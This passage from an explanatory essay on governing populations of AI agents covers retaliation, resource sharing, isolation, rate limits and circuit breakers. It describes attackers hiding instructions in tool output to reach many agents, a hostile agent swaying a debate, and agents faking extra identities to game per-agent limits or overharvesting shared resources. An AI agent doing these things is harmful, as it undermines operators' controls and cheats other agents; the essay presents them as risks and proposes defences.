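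Experiments with agents have covered only parts of this list. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, agents used their beams to secure apples and territory, not to punish over-picking. Danassis and colleagues point out that such territories can increase inequality, and they present turn-taking as a fairer kind of boundary. Rehm's LLM agents could vote on laws and expel members, which preserved some groups at the expense of those expelled. In the DeepMind swarm, the agents that objected to cheating could not penalize it.

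*Comparative Ecology*, also by Miller and Drexler, describes the best-known test of retaliation, Robert Axelrod's two tournaments between programs that people had written. Two programs meet repeatedly, and each time both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. TIT FOR TAT, which won both tournaments, cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. In Axelrod's simulations of changing populations, programs that always defected became more common while there were trusting programs to exploit, then died out as TIT FOR TAT took over.

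So little retaliation is enough because of how the game is scored. Over 200 moves, two TIT FOR TAT programs playing each other earn 600 points each. A constant defector earns 204 against TIT FOR TAT and 200 against another defector. If programs meet at random, TIT FOR TAT does better than the defectors once it makes up more than about one in 400 programs.

But this works only if a program can recognize an opponent that has cheated it. A defector that could return under a new name before each move would earn 5 points every time, or 1,000 in all, while TIT FOR TAT earned nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that agents on the open internet could do this, because nobody has the authority to issue identities to all of them.

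Retaliation also works poorly for a common-pool resource, because an agent that responds to overfishing by taking more fish hurts the moderate agents as much as the greedy one. The group has to exclude or fine only the offender, which requires monitors and a way to agree. Both are easy to corrupt when the agents are LLMs. Reid and colleagues cite research in which a single persuasive, hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. They also note that language models tend to overweight praise and underweight criticism when passing on reputations, so a bad record may fade as it spreads.

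Without enforcement, restraint can be a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. If successful captains buy more boats, or others copy them, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that developers need to work on the conditions under which agents interact as well as on the behavior of each model. They offer an analogy rather than measurements, but it agrees with the fisheries of Piatti and colleagues, where a single selfish newcomer reduced the number of groups that survived.

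### Limits on contact

Unlike a fishing village, a computer can make some rules impossible to break. *Comparative Ecology* proposes enforcing ownership through encapsulation, which lets one program use another only in ways the second allows. This would make theft impossible rather than just punishable. *Markets and Computation* makes encapsulation one of the foundations of its computing markets.

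Such protection blocks only the actions it covers. Tierra's write protection did not stop parasites from running their neighbors' code, and OpenAI's isolation of its agents did not cover the service they fetched software from. An operator therefore has to protect every shared part of the substrate, including parts that nobody intended for communication.

Separating agents into groups limits how far a behavior can spread even if they do communicate. In the earlier example of posts on a shared record, 20 readers a day gave R = 2.4 when posts lasted three days. If only five readers a day could see each post, R would be 0.6, and the behavior would usually die out. When selection acts between groups, separation can also protect against parasites, as the spirals did for hypercycles. But separation blocks useful techniques along with harmful ones, and it doesn't stop several groups from inventing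 the same behavior independently.

Shared tools can reconnect groups that appear separate. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could hide instructions in a popular tool's output and so reach agents at many organizations that have no dealings with one another. They recommend that tool publishers sign their releases so that agents can check where a tool came from, and that agents treat all tool output as untrusted. A signature would not help if the publisher's own release were harmful. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents rely on. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year.

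### Limits on rate

When demand exceeds supply, the simplest response is to cut every request by the same factor, but this hurts agents that have already held back. Under the rule in Huang and colleagues' server experiment, if four agents each requested 4 of the 20 teraflops and a fifth requested 8, the fifth would gain at the others' expense. A server could instead fill small requests first and divide what is left among the larger ones. All five agents would then get 4 teraflops, so the fifth would gain nothing by requesting 8.

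The fifth agent could get around this rule by registering twice and requesting 4 teraflops under each name. The server would receive six equal requests and give each a sixth of its 20 teraflops, so the fifth agent would get 6.7 in total and the others 3.3 each. Any limit per agent has this weakness if new identities are easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. That is an average of 88 agents per person, so a limit per agent would allow the average person 88 times as much as intended.

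Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a person and giving each person only one root credential. An operator could then apply the limit to people instead of agents. But the identity checks this requires are hard to do at scale, and there is no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents.

A limit per agent is not enough, even if no agent fakes its identity. The lake in the regrowth model can replace at most 10 units a round, so five agents with a limit of 2 each are safe at a healthy stock. A sixth agent raises the possible catch to 12, and the stock can then collapse even if every agent obeys the limit. The operator has to limit the total catch and reduce each agent's allowance as more agents arrive.

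A *circuit breaker* stops activity altogether once it passes a threshold, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Reid and colleagues recommend breakers that limit how often each agent acts, how often it calls tools and how many resources it uses in total, but note that the thresholds are hard to choose. If a threshold is low, the breaker interrupts normal bursts of work, while if it is high, the breaker may trip only after a loop has passed its tipping point.

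Halting a server to end an overload works only if the breaker rejects requests during the halt and the programs do not all try again when it ends. Suppose the operator of the server in the retry example, which can process 100 requests a second, halts it for ten seconds and lets the 80 new requests that arrive each second wait in a queue. At least 800 requests are waiting when the server restarts, and they take eight seconds to process. The programs wait only one second before sending their requests again, so the overload returns.

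A circuit breaker is harder to organize when a loop runs through several companies' systems. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator could halt such a cascade, and that nobody has brought the operators together to agree on a procedure. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered a general halt would have legal protection for the interruption it caused.
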